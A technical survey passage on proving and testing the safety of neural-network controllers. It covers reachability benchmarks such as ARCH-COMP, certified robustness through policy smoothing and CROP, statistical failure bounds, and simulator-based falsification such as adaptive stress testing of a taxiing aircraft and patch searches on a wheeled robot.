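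|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 4.84 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.34 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.17 | 51.5 |

Tools for real plants do the same with more flexible shapes. Some use Taylor models (polynomials with an error range), and others use zonotopes (many-sided shapes that record how the variables depend on one another). When the slack is still too large, the tools divide the starting set and follow each piece separately.

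### What tools can prove about closed loops

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) compares five tools on twelve closed-loop benchmarks. The networks have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the time horizons range from under a second to 40 seconds. The table shows six of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon | Control steps | Outcome |
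|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 50 | Five tools proved it |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 6 s | 30 | Two tools proved it for an ordinary controller, five for one trained to be robust |
| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 12 | 5 s | 50 | Two tools proved it |
| Airplane staying on course | 12 | 2 s | 20 | Four tools found a violation |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | About 500 | One tool proved it for a smaller starting set |
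| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | No tool proved it for the full starting set |

In the cruise control benchmark, the car ahead suddenly brakes, and the tool must prove that the following car keeps a safe distance. All five tools did this in under 30 seconds. On the much harder quadrotor benchmark, CORA needed 30 seconds, CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour, and JuliaReach succeeded only with every starting range shrunk to a hundredth of its size.

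The number of state variables explains only part of the difficulty. The cart has four, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so slack can build up over about 500 steps. CORA, the only tool to prove anything about the cart, first cut each starting range to 40%, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. The spacecraft has simple dynamics, but its speed limit depends on its distance from the target, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute the failures to this nonlinear requirement. JuliaReach found a proof when it halved the range of starting speeds. Simulations over the full range look safe, but nobody has proved that it is.

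The way a controller is trained can make it easier to verify. The benchmark with the obstacle has two controllers of the same size. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other on sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 423 seconds to prove the first one safe and 2 seconds to prove the second one safe. This result comes from a single task, but it gives a developer who needs a proof good reason to plan for it during training.

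Whether a closed-loop system is proved safe can also depend on how people respond. In the VerticalCAS benchmark, networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below another aircraft for ten seconds. For one starting descent rate, 22.5 feet per second, four tools proved the aircraft safe if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration that the advisory allows. Three of them also tested a pilot who chooses the acceleration that brings the two aircraft closest together, and all three found a violation.

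On the same benchmarks and hardware, the returning tools proved only one more case in 2025 than in 2024. Driving models and VLA models are far too large for these tools to analyze in a closed loop.

### Controllers that read images

A camera image has thousands of pixels, and no simple equation links them to the position of an aircraft. Bounding each pixel's value separately is a poor substitute for such an equation, because almost every image within those bounds is random speckle that no camera would record.

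The linearizenn_2024 benchmark avoids this by putting an image generator in front of the controller, which steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. The generator is a second network, trained on such images, that produces the view for a given sideways position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, and eight tools besides SobolBox settled every question. The proofs hold for every image the generator can produce, so they cover glare or a dirty lens only if the generator learned to produce those too.

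Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, use a simulator instead. They cover the plant's possible states with a grid, have the simulator render the camera image at each grid point, and record the command that the network gives for it. The image then drops out of the problem, which leaves a table of states and commands. Hamilton-Jacobi analysis turns this table into a map of future failures. It gives each state a value:

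V(x) = smallest distance to the unsafe region along the path that starts at x

The distance is negative inside the unsafe region, so a negative V means the controller will eventually fail from that state. The method computes V by working backward in time from the unsafe region. Chakraborty and Bansal applied it to a taxiing aircraft and an indoor robot, then examined the images from the failing states to see what had caused the network's errors.

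The amount of computation depends on the number of state variables and hardly at all on the number of pixels, so the method suits large vision networks that control simple systems. However, each added state variable multiplies the size of the grid. The result is an approximation, not a proof, because the method only guesses the network's commands between grid points. It applies only to the scenery and lighting in the simulator, so a different time of day requires a new set of images.

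### Choosing a controller for unfamiliar conditions

Sometimes an engineer can describe the range of new inputs but not the correct response to them. *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2023) uses verification to choose among several trained networks in this situation. The method assumes that networks which have properly learned a task will give similar commands in new conditions, while those that haven't will go wrong in different ways.

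The researchers train several networks for the same task with different random starting weights. For each pair, a verifier finds the largest difference between the two outputs anywhere in the new input range. It does this by checking whether the outputs can differ by more than a series of thresholds, such as 1 and then 0.5. A network's score is its average disagreement with the others. The researchers discard the networks with the highest scores, recalculate and repeat until the remaining ones broadly agree.

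The three test problems were balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill, and internet congestion control, where a neural network sets how fast a computer sends data based on recent delays and losses. The method picked out networks that coped with the new conditions without using any examples from those conditions.

Agreement is still weaker evidence than a proof of safety. All the networks learn from the same data or simulator, so they can all output the same wrong command if that source leaves something out. The method works best for discarding unreliable candidates before other tests. It may become easier to apply because the question format that VNN-COMP adopted in 2026 lets one question refer to several networks.

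### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

A failed proof helps an engineer find where a controller may go wrong. Retraining on those cases can fix them but cause new failures elsewhere. Blocking the last bad command is often too late, because by then the car may be going too fast to avoid the obstacle.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that looks for an earlier correction. It works on controllers that divide the plant's states into a finite number of cells and give one fixed command in each cell. The tool follows the reachable set forward until the set touches an unsafe state, then searches for a different command that keeps the plant safe from there. If there is none, it goes back one step and tries again. It records states from which no command can prevent a failure, so that later searches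 can avoid them. Finally, it looks for one set of changes that satisfies all the corrections, and leaves every other cell unchanged.

Any controller the method returns is safe for the modelled plant, up to the stated horizon. The search always ends, but it may not find a repair. Kresse and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In adaptive cruise control, it repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. When the tool knew in advance which states no controller could keep safe, it changed about 8% of the cells, whereas retraining on the failures that another verifier found changed 97%. A separate retraining method that lacked this knowledge left none of the controllers fully safe in simulation.

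The third task, controlling a small car, shows how hard a failed proof can be to interpret. The original controller had no unsafe runs in 1,000 simulations, yet the verifier reported a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the 39 cells contained a rare failure or the verifier's bounds were too loose. Changing a few cells has little downside in either case, but a developer shouldn't assume that every such repair fixed a real bug.

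In the spacecraft docking task, the method certified three controllers up to the point of docking. None of them was the ARCH-COMP controller, so that case remains open. The method also requires dividing the states into cells, which is feasible for a few state variables but not for images.

### What the input set leaves out

The main objection to all these proofs is that someone has to specify the input set in advance, and the set usually omits broken sensors and late commands. None of the twelve problem descriptions in the ARCH-COMP benchmarks includes a faulty sensor. Apart from the starting states, their only uncertainties are the pilot's choice of acceleration in VerticalCAS and an error of at most 0.0001 in one vehicle's acceleration.

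One reply is to enlarge the set, as Cersyve does by covering every starting state within the plant's limits. It still assumes that the controller knows the true state. An engineer can add a measurement error e as another input, and in the example above the plant then moves to 0.2x − e. The state stays between −1 and 1 as long as the error never exceeds 0.8, but linear relaxation without splitting proves this only for errors up to 0.2. A certified budget is therefore a lower limit on what the controller tolerates, and a small one may only mean that the verifier's bounds are loose.

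Verifiers can handle only tiny changes to images. Ladner and colleagues report on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes and gets 83.5% of them right. For 66.0% of the photographs, a verifier proved that the answer stays right even if every pixel changes by up to two brightness levels out of 255. A network trained to withstand changes of eight levels gets 57.2% right, with proofs for 35.5%. Mud on a lens changes pixels by far more than that, and for larger changes researchers often settle for a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. Randomized smoothing, for example, gives such a guarantee by averaging a network's answers over many noisy copies of the input.

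Another reply is to model the sensor, so that the set contains realistic changes rather than arbitrary ones. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, the generator slants images of handwritten digits. Six tools settled all 72 questions, proving 64 of them. Another benchmark models the movement of a camera in a room. The best tools settled 99 of its 100 questions, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Verifiers can therefore handle realistic kinds of disturbance, but not yet disturbances as large as a moving robot would meet.

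A proof can include sensor failures, but this makes it harder. If a frozen camera keeps delivering its last picture, the next command depends on that old reading as well as on the present state. The engineer has to add the old reading to the plant's state variables, and a delay of several steps adds several readings. This works for plants with few variables, but the added variables soon exceed what reachability tools can handle. In the example plant, a dead sensor that always reads zero leaves the plant without control, so a proof is possible only if the engineer also limits how long the failure lasts and how far the plant is from its target when the failure begins.

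Unfamiliar objects are even harder to cover with a proof. An engineer who can describe a horse on a motorway precisely enough to include it in the input set has already thought of it, and could add it to the training data. Amir and colleagues compare networks with each other, which doesn't require knowing the right answer for each new input but still requires describing the range those inputs come from.

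The timing of a controller's commands can reverse a verification result. In ARCH-COMP's single-pendulum benchmark, the network gives a new command every 0.05 seconds, and four tools proved that the pendulum enters its safe range in time and stays there. The fifth tool, immrax, can only model a controller that acts continuously. For the same network and pendulum under continuous control, it found a starting point from which the pendulum arrives too late. A proof for one control period therefore doesn't guarantee the same result for another, and if an input flood delays the commands, the controller no longer runs under the conditions the proof assumed.

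## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

Exhaustive proofs need the controller's weights and the plant's equations, which limits them to small systems. Statistical guarantees need only the results of test runs, so engineers can also use them for larger systems.

### Policy smoothing

Policy smoothing protects against an attacker who alters the observations. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proposed adding random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each observation before the controller uses it. Engineers run this noisy controller many times without an attacker and estimate p, the probability that it succeeds. The attacker may then change the observations by δ₁, δ₂ and so on, as long as the combined size stays within a budget B for the whole episode:

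√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) ≤ B

Here ‖δ₁‖ is the size of the change at step 1, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its numbers. The guarantee is:

success rate under attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula works because noise hides small changes. If every reading varies by about 0.2, a reading an attacker has shifted by 0.05 looks much like an ordinary one, so the controller's behaviour can't differ much between the two.

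The guarantee applies only to the noisy controller, so the noise has to stay on during operation. Developers usually add it during training too. More noise makes B/σ smaller but eventually lowers p.

### Why an adaptive attacker is harder to cover

For an image classifier, the attacker chooses one change before the noise is added. The noisy input then follows one of two bell curves of the same width, with centres at most B apart. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, identifies the outcome whose probability falls most under such a shift, and this gives the formula.

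In a closed loop, the attacker can watch the controller's first action, which reveals something about the noise in the first observation, and use that information to choose the second change. The total disturbance over both steps then no longer follows a shifted bell curve, so the proof for classifiers no longer applies.

Kumar and colleagues repaired the proof by working backward. They first showed that an attacker gains nothing by choosing changes at random or by leaving part of the budget unspent. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so only the size of the last change matters, and that size is the remaining budget. The attacker already knows this amount one step earlier, so they could merge the last two changes into one change at the earlier step without altering the worst-case probability. Repeating this moves the whole budget to the first step, where the attacker has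 not yet seen any noise and the classifier formula applies.

The bound is also tight. Kumar and colleagues constructed a one-step game in which the success rate falls exactly to the guaranteed value, so improving the formula would require assuming more about the task or the controller.

### What the budget allows

The table applies the formula to a controller with p = 0.99 and σ = 0.2.

| Total budget B | Same change at each of 100 steps | Guaranteed success rate |
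|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 97% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 91% |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 63% |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.4% |

The guarantee is still useful at a budget of 0.2, but over 100 steps that budget allows only 0.02 per step, a tenth of the noise the controller itself adds. The same budget allows half as much per step in an episode four times as long.

The last row also applies to a single burst of size 1, where the guarantee is very weak whether or not the controller would fail. For example, with noise of 0.2 on every measurement, the one-variable plant from earlier stays in its safe range through a single error of 1 about 97% of the time. An engineer who had seen 300 clean runs could guarantee only a 0.4% probability of staying in that range, and 10,000 clean runs would raise this to 6%.

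Even a small change to an image can exceed the budget. Kumar and colleagues used 84 × 84-pixel video-game frames. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of size 0.2 spread evenly over one frame alters each pixel by about 0.6 on a 0-to-255 scale. A speck of mud that turns 100 white pixels black makes a change of size 10, fifty times the budget in the second row. The guarantee does not cover late observations, because the formula applies only to altered readings.

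Kumar and colleagues tested the method on balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill, and the video games Pong and Freeway, using 10,000 episodes for each guarantee. On the pole and on a single round of Pong, the noisy controllers' guaranteed performance was higher than ordinary controllers' performance under an actual attack. The method gave no useful guarantee for a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side scores 21 goals, because the formula allows for one early change ruining every later reward, even though each round of Pong depends only slightly on the one before. The noisy controllers resisted the researchers' attacks much better than guaranteed, but those attacks may have been weak.

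### Certificates for actions and total reward

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, limit the attacker differently, allowing a change of up to ε at every step. They study controllers that assign a value to each possible action and choose the highest. CROP averages these values over many noisy copies of the observation and scales them to lie between 0 and 1. The chosen action then stays the same for any change smaller than this radius:

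r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(highest value) − Φ⁻¹(second-highest value))

With σ = 0.2 and values of 0.8 and 0.6, r is 0.059. If the change at each step stays below that step's radius, the attacker cannot affect the run.

Requiring every action to stay the same is stricter than necessary, so CROP also bounds the total reward. Over H steps, the changes add up to at most ε√H, and the median reward under attack is at least the reward at this percentile of runs without an attack:

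percentile = Φ(−ε√H/σ)

With ε = 0.02, H = 100 and σ = 0.2, the median total reward under attack is at least the 16th percentile of total reward without an attack. With ε = 0.05, the guarantee drops to the 0.6th percentile, close to the worst run in a sample of a few hundred. A third method, for tasks without randomness, follows every action that an allowed change could cause and finds the worst total reward. This gives tighter bounds, but the number of branches can grow very quickly.

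Wu and colleagues compared nine training methods on Pong, Freeway, pole balancing and a highway-driving simulation, and found that none was best on every task. RadialRL, which trains against worst-case changes, had the strongest certificates on Freeway, and a version of SA-MDP, which penalises changes of action, had the strongest on Pong. Freeway controllers tolerated noise with σ up to 1.0, while Pong controllers needed σ between about 0.01 and 0.03. On Pong, the search gave non-zero guarantees only for small changes. Some methods performed equally well under attack but had very different certificates, a difference that attack tests alone would not have revealed.

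*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) criticises CROP for assuming an attacker who does not adapt. This objection doesn't affect the exhaustive search, which covers every allowed change. ReCePS bounds how far an attack can shift the probabilities of whole runs, then solves an optimisation problem to find the lowest average reward within that limit. It also covers attack budgets measured by the sum of absolute changes or by the number of actions replaced.

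In tests with 10,000 runs and 99% confidence, ReCePS certified higher rewards than policy smoothing at larger budgets, especially on Freeway, though the advantage shrank as σ grew. On pole balancing, ReCePS took 0.016 seconds per budget, compared with 0.039 for policy smoothing. For any distribution of rewards, there is a one-step game in which an attacker reaches the limit given by Kumar and colleagues for every reward level at once, so the higher certified rewards do not reflect a better worst-case bound. If both methods' bounds are valid, the difference must come from how each handles a limited number of runs.

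### Work since 2025

Recent training methods aim to produce controllers with better certificates. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, note that the certified reward drops quickly to zero as the budget grows, and that even at small budgets it is well below the same controller's reward without noise. CAMP trains two networks. The first learns the task in the usual way. The second learns to copy the first network's actions and is also rewarded for a larger margin between its own best action and the alternatives. Wang and colleagues report certified rewards up to twice those of earlier training methods. CAMP works only for controllers that choose from a fixed list of actions.

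Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend ReCePS to a measure that penalises occasional disasters:

risk-adjusted reward = (1/β) × ln(E[exp(β × total reward)]), with β below zero

Suppose one controller always scores 8, while another scores 10 in nine runs out of ten and 0 in the tenth. The second has the higher average, 9, but with β = −1 its risk-adjusted reward is 2.3. In experiments on standard control tasks and a machine-replacement problem, Li and colleagues found that training with some risk aversion generally raised the certified bounds, especially for large budgets. This held even when they certified the ordinary average reward. Too much risk aversion lowered the bounds because the controllers became too cautious.

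Reward certificates suit continuous commands better than action certificates do, because a steering angle nearly always changes a little when the input does. The hill-climbing car in the 2021 experiments already had a continuous command. Policy smoothing uses only the outcomes of runs, so in principle it can handle a network of any size. For a VLA model, the difficulties would be the noise on every pixel and the number of trials. At a minute each, 10,000 trials on one robot would take a week of nonstop running, and the certified budget would still be tiny compared with a smudge on the lens.

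### Counting failures in sampled runs

Without an attacker, an engineer can bound the failure rate by counting failures in test runs. If a controller fails with probability q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when q is about 3/n, so an engineer who sees no failures in n runs can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below that limit. The limit is about 1% for 300 runs and 0.1% for 3,000. A single failure in 300 runs raises it to about 1.6%.

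The runs must be independent. Three hundred clips from one drive share a route and weather, so they provide much less evidence than 300 separate drives. Choosing a controller by its results on these runs also weakens the evidence. A controller that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 300 runs without a failure. If a developer tests twenty such controllers, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. The developer should therefore test the chosen controller again on new runs.

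Conformal prediction bounds the result of the next run instead of the failure rate. Suppose an engineer records how close a car came to a wall in each of 99 runs, and the fifth-smallest distance is 0.3 metres. If the next run happens under the same conditions, its distance is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 runs, so the car has at most a 5% chance of coming closer than 0.3 metres. The method requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Engineers also use it to set alarm thresholds.

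The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineer might have collected, and for about one set in twenty, the true chance is above 9%. The 5% is also an average over conditions, so a car that comes too close every time it snows can satisfy the bound if snow is rare enough.

### When conditions change

More runs do not correct for the wrong test conditions. Cleaveland and colleagues trained six controllers to steer a small racing car around a hallway corner using 21 lidar beams, which measure distance with laser light. They ran each controller 50,000 times on each of three lidar models: the one used in training, one in which five beams give falsely long readings, and one that a neural network learned from recordings of a real car. The table shows the safety margin each controller keeps in at least 90% of runs, with 95% confidence. A negative value means the car breaks its distance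 limit.

| Controller | Training lidar | Five false beams | Learned lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | −0.111 | −0.122 |
| 2 | 0.059 | −0.084 | −0.085 |
| 3 | 0.037 | −0.165 | −0.119 |
| 4 | 0.091 | −0.026 | −0.106 |
| 5 | 0.067 | −0.041 | −0.080 |
| 6 | 0.050 | −0.030 | −0.055 |

All six controllers met the requirement on the training lidar and failed it on both of the others. The ranking also changed. Controller 1 had the largest margin on the training lidar and the worst result on the learned one, while controller 6 went from fifth place to first. In a second experiment, with an underwater vehicle following a pipeline, the controllers that were riskier in a simple model were also riskier in a detailed simulator. A ranking may therefore carry over when two systems are similar, but a developer can't assume it will.

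Cleaveland and colleagues also showed that if conditions change but the paths of the old and new systems never differ by more than Δ, the safety margin shrinks by at most Δ. One way to calculate Δ is to multiply the largest possible effects of each component, but this greatly overestimates it, as bounding the terms separately does in a reachability proof. For the one-variable plant, this method gives a bound after ten steps of 476 times the change in measurement error, while the true difference never exceeds 1.4 times that change.

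They therefore estimated the difference for the car from 5,000 pairs of runs with the same starting points. Under the resulting bound, controller 6's worst tenth of runs on the learned lidar would break the limit by at most 1.63 on average, and the measured figure was 0.10. The bound was correct but too loose to show that any controller was safe. Estimating it also required runs on the new system, which could have measured the risk directly.

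Another approach is to reweight the test runs. If snow makes up 1% of the tests and 10% of real driving, each snowy run counts ten times as much and the others count slightly less. This corrects both failure rates and conformal bounds if the engineer knows the real proportions. Reweighting can't correct for a condition that never occurred in the tests.

A more general method assumes only a limit d on the shift, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than d between the test conditions and the real conditions. The failure rate then rises by at most d. For example, a shift of 5% raises the 1% limit from 300 failure-free runs to 6%. This method covers any kind of change, including unfamiliar objects, but its guarantee can be much weaker than necessary. Policy smoothing with B = σ corresponds to a shift of 38%, so for a 99% success rate in testing, the general method guarantees only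 61%. The smoothing formula guarantees 91% because it uses the exact shape of the noise.

The value of d still has to come from real conditions. To show with 95% confidence that situations missing from the tests make up less than 1% of driving, a developer needs about 300 independent samples of real driving, none of which includes such a situation. This saves effort only if recording real conditions takes less effort than running the controller in them, as it may for a company that already collects video from cars with human drivers.

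## Searching simulators for inputs that cause failure

Random testing seldom finds a rare failure, even over thousands of runs. Falsification is an automated search for a disturbance that makes the controller break a stated requirement. Engineers usually run it in a simulator, because a search may take thousands of runs and ends in a crash when it succeeds.

### The search loop

A search program chooses a sequence of disturbances, simulates the closed loop with them, scores how close the run came to failure, and uses the score to choose the next sequence. It repeats these steps until it finds a failure or runs out of time.

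The one-variable plant shows why the score matters. With measurement errors, its state follows x(next) = 0.5x − 0.7e, and |x| must not exceed 1. Suppose each error can be as large as 0.8, slightly above the tolerated 0.71, and a run lasts 20 steps from rest. If the errors are drawn uniformly between −0.8 and 0.8, fewer than one run in 1,000 fails, because failure requires several large errors in a row with the same sign.

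A guided search can score each run as 1 minus the largest |x|. It starts with no errors, tries −0.8 and 0.8 at each step in turn, and keeps whichever value lowers the score most. The first three errors lower the score to 0.44, 0.16 and 0.02, and the fourth takes x to 1.05. The search needs at most eight simulations after the first. If the score recorded only success or failure, the first three errors would have shown no progress.

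Random sampling doesn't use the score, so it finds failures slowly. But if the samples follow real operating conditions, the share of failed runs estimates the real failure rate. Guided searches don't provide this estimate because they favor bad cases. Evolutionary search keeps the most harmful disturbances found so far and makes small random changes to them. It needs no equations for the plant. Cyranka and colleagues used it to find bad starting points for the pendulum.

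Tools such as S-TaLiRo and Breach search for a run that violates a requirement written in temporal logic. A common score for a run is its robustness value, which is negative when the run violates the requirement. In *NeuralExplorer*, Goyal and Duggirala argue that the results stop being useful if the engineer later changes the error threshold or the settling time. Their method trains a network to predict how far the starting state must move to shift the trajectory by a given amount. The engineer picks a target state, simulates a run, measures how far it misses the target, corrects the starting state and repeats. For a simulated quadrotor with a neural controller, the average miss was between 0.014 and 1.09 after one correction, depending on the target, and between 0.004 and 0.04 after five. The method changes only the starting state, so it does not test the controller against corrupted readings.

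### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the most likely path to failure, because a search for any failure may return an absurd disturbance, such as a sensor that is wrong by the maximum amount at every step. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), a second learner, the adversary, chooses a disturbance at each step and receives a reward. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) treats the simulator as a black box, so the learner needs no access to the controller's weights or the plant's equations.

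If a₀, a₁ and so on are the disturbances and p(a) is the likelihood of each, the objective is:

maximise p(a₀) × p(a₁) × … × p(aₜ₋₁), provided that the run ends in failure

This form assumes that the disturbances are independent. Reinforcement learning needs a reward at each step, so the product becomes a sum of logarithms:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run reaches a failure | 0 |
| The run continues | log p(a) |
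| The run ends without a failure | −α − β × distance to failure |

The constants α and β are very large, so the learner first finds any failure and then looks for a more likely one. It uses the distance term to identify runs that came close to failure without reaching it. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) adds another reward at each step to guide the search. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) lists tree search, deep reinforcement learning and an exploration method called go-explore as possible learners.

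### A taxiing aircraft

Camera images are a problem for AST because the adversary would have to choose a change for every pixel. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) reduced this choice to a single number. Their controller steered a simulated Cessna along a taxiway, using one image per second from a camera on the right wing. They shrank each image to 8 × 16 grey pixels and used a network with 32 ReLU neurons, so that a verifier could analyse it quickly.

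At each step, the adversary chooses how far any pixel may change, δ, and whether to push the rudder command up or down. The verifier, Marabou, then computes which image change within δ pushes the command furthest in that direction. Smaller values of δ count as more likely, following a bell curve centred on zero.

The controller had looked safe in 400 random simulations with different clouds, times of day and starting positions. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was never more than about 1 metre from the centre. A run counted as a failure if the aircraft strayed more than 10 metres. The table shows what tree search found when every disturbance had the same strength. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

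| Pixel limit δ | Failure found | Steps to failure | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | No | – | – |
| 0.027 | No | – | – |
| 0.028 | Yes | 26 | −126 |
| 0.035 | Yes | 21 | −148 |
| 0.040 | Yes | 11 | −98 |

A change of 0.028 is about seven brightness levels out of 255. At 0.040, constantly pushing the aircraft left was enough to cause a failure. At 0.035 it wasn't, but the adversary could still cause one by turning the aircraft right first and then sharply left. Julian and colleagues also replaced the verifier with 5,000 random image changes per step, using the most effective one. With δ at 0.035, the aircraft then never strayed beyond 5 metres.

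The search also helped identify a cause of the failures. The adversarial images were most effective against the network when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between the painted dashes. When Julian and colleagues replayed the adversary from different points along the taxiway, only the aircraft that crossed in a gap reached the edge. A developer can respond by, for example, adding such views to the training data.

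However, the "most likely failure" that the search reports may not be the most likely one. When the adversary could choose among six disturbances instead of two, with the same limit of 0.035, the log-likelihood of the failure it found fell from −148 to −250. The six included the original two, so the search missed a likelier sequence that was still available. The likelihood also depends only on the largest pixel change, so a pattern computed by a verifier gets the same likelihood as random speckle of the same strength. The comparison with 5,000 random changes suggests that such harmful patterns are very rare.

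### Using explanations to guide the search

Julian and colleagues computed a new disturbance for every frame, but dirt on a lens stays in the same place as the scene changes. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) looked for a fixed disturbance that would work across many scenes. They tested a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot whose network turns camera images into speed and steering commands to keep it on a taped track.

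They grouped 16,048 recorded images by appearance and by the robot's motion, and took one image from each of the 51 groups. For each image, they used Integrated Gradients to estimate how much each pixel contributes to the network's output. They added up the results to map the regions that most influence steering.

The search adds, removes, moves and resizes up to ten small circular patches of noise, and tends to place them where the map shows strong influence. It scores each pattern by the average change in steering across the 51 images and by the number of pixels changed. It keeps an archive of up to 20 patterns that no other pattern beats on both scores. After the search, Sohail and colleagues ran each archived pattern in the simulator and counted how many made the rover leave the track.

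They compared the full method with three reduced versions, running each 30 times with 1,000 attempts per run.

| Search | Images used for scoring | Archive during search | Explanation map | Median success rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 51 | No | No | 53.85% | 63 min |
| Single-image | 1 | Yes | No | 50.0% | 49 min |
| Multi-image | 51 | Yes | No | 57.5% | 76 min |
| Explanation-guided | 51 | Yes | Yes | 70.0% | 99 min |

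The explanation map accounted for most of the improvement. The full method succeeded significantly more often than each of the others, but the three reduced versions did not differ from one another by a statistically significant amount. The guided search took about 60% longer than the unguided one for the same number of attempts.

Even with guidance, 30% of the archived patterns in a typical run caused no failure. The search rewards changes in the steering command, which the closed loop can often correct on later frames. Simulating the rover inside the search would score the outcome directly but make each attempt much slower.

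### Searching with a safe set and a preview

Like the cersyve benchmark, another method replaces long simulations with a one-step check, but the engineer computes the safe set from a model of the plant instead of training a network to mark it. The set contains the states from which some allowed command keeps the plant in the set under any permitted disturbance. A network verifier then searches the set for a state where the controller's command could take the plant out of it.

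*One Stack, Diverse Vehicles* (Nenchev, 2025) applies this check to adaptive cruise control on three vehicle designs. Each design's safe set accounts for its sensor range, its measurement errors and a delay of 0.1 to 0.4 seconds before a command takes effect. The design with the shortest control cycle had the largest safe set. The check took minutes per vehicle for both a conventional and a neural controller.

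A safe set can be too cautious because it is computed as if the worst disturbance could come at any step. Suppose the one-variable plant with commands limited to 0.15 also receives an outside push of up to 0.05 per step. If the pushes are unpredictable, the plant is safe only up to |x| = 0.5, so the check rejects a controller that lets x reach 0.6. But if the controller is given a correct forecast that the next two pushes will each be 0.05 toward zero, it can bring x from 0.6 to 0.52 and then 0.42, so the rejection is a false alarm.

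Advance knowledge of this kind is called a disturbance preview. In lane keeping, the disturbance is the shape of the road, and the controller already receives the path ahead. *On the Value of Preview Information For Safety Control* (2021) shows that with a five-step preview, a lane-keeping system can operate safely from starting states outside the safe set computed without a preview.

Researchers have since combined preview with a network verifier and falsified three neural lane-keeping controllers within minutes. The method found counterexamples even where the network, in normal conditions, matched a conventional controller that plans by optimisation. Preview reduced false alarms because the safe set no longer had to allow for the road bending in any direction without warning. A counterexample still needs a follow-up simulation, because it shows only that the car could leave the safe set,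 not that it would leave the lane on a particular road. The controller may also never reach the counterexample's state during ordinary driving.

### Separating mistakes from impossible situations

A search can find a crash that no controller could have avoided. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues therefore check whether a safe alternative existed (*Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, 2025). They call a state safe if some policy can avoid every unsafe outcome from there. A fault is a decision that leads from a safe state to one that may be unsafe.

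If another object hits the car and nothing could have prevented it, the controller committed no fault. If the car accelerates toward a wall, the fault is the last decision after which it could no longer stop. Earlier decisions, such as turning onto the street, are not faults, because the car could still have stopped after them.

The method first generates unsafe runs. Where an action can have several outcomes, it favours those that bring the controlled system closer to an unsafe state. This produced many more unsafe runs than choosing outcomes evenly. The method then works backward along each run, searching for a safe alternative from every state and storing the results for reuse. Jain and colleagues tested small networks on problems such as balancing a pole and driving a truck that sometimes fails to brake. Their main algorithm found at least one fault in 86% of the unsafe runs, and almost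 always exactly one. They deliberately chose unsafe networks, so this figure doesn't describe learned controllers in general.

An earlier paper, *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018), avoids impossible situations from the start. It begins some runs on the boundary of the safe set, where a safe command still exists but the margin for error is small. If the controller fails there while the disturbances stay within their limits, a better controller could have avoided the failure.

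These definitions are based on the plant's true state, which can be unfair to the controller when its inputs are wrong. Suppose the plant with the limited command starts at 0.5 and the controller loses three readings. Before the third step without a reading, x is 0.72 and a command of −0.15 would still keep the plant safe. Fault analysis therefore attributes the failure to the controller for sending zero, even though it had no reading to act on. For corrupted inputs, it is fairer to ask whether any controller could have kept the plant safe with the same observations.

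The strict definition of safety can also miss bad decisions. If every action carries some tiny chance of a crash, no state counts as safe, so choosing the most dangerous action does not count as a fault. Engineers would have to add probabilities to the method to catch that mistake.

### What a search result proves

A failure found in a simulator proves that this version of the controller fails under those disturbances in that simulator. If the simulator is repeatable, an engineer can replay the run to find the cause and to test later versions. A failure found this way doesn't show how often the problem occurs. For example, the 70% success rate of the explanation-guided search is the share of deliberately harmful patterns that worked, so it doesn't measure how often the rover leaves the track in normal use.

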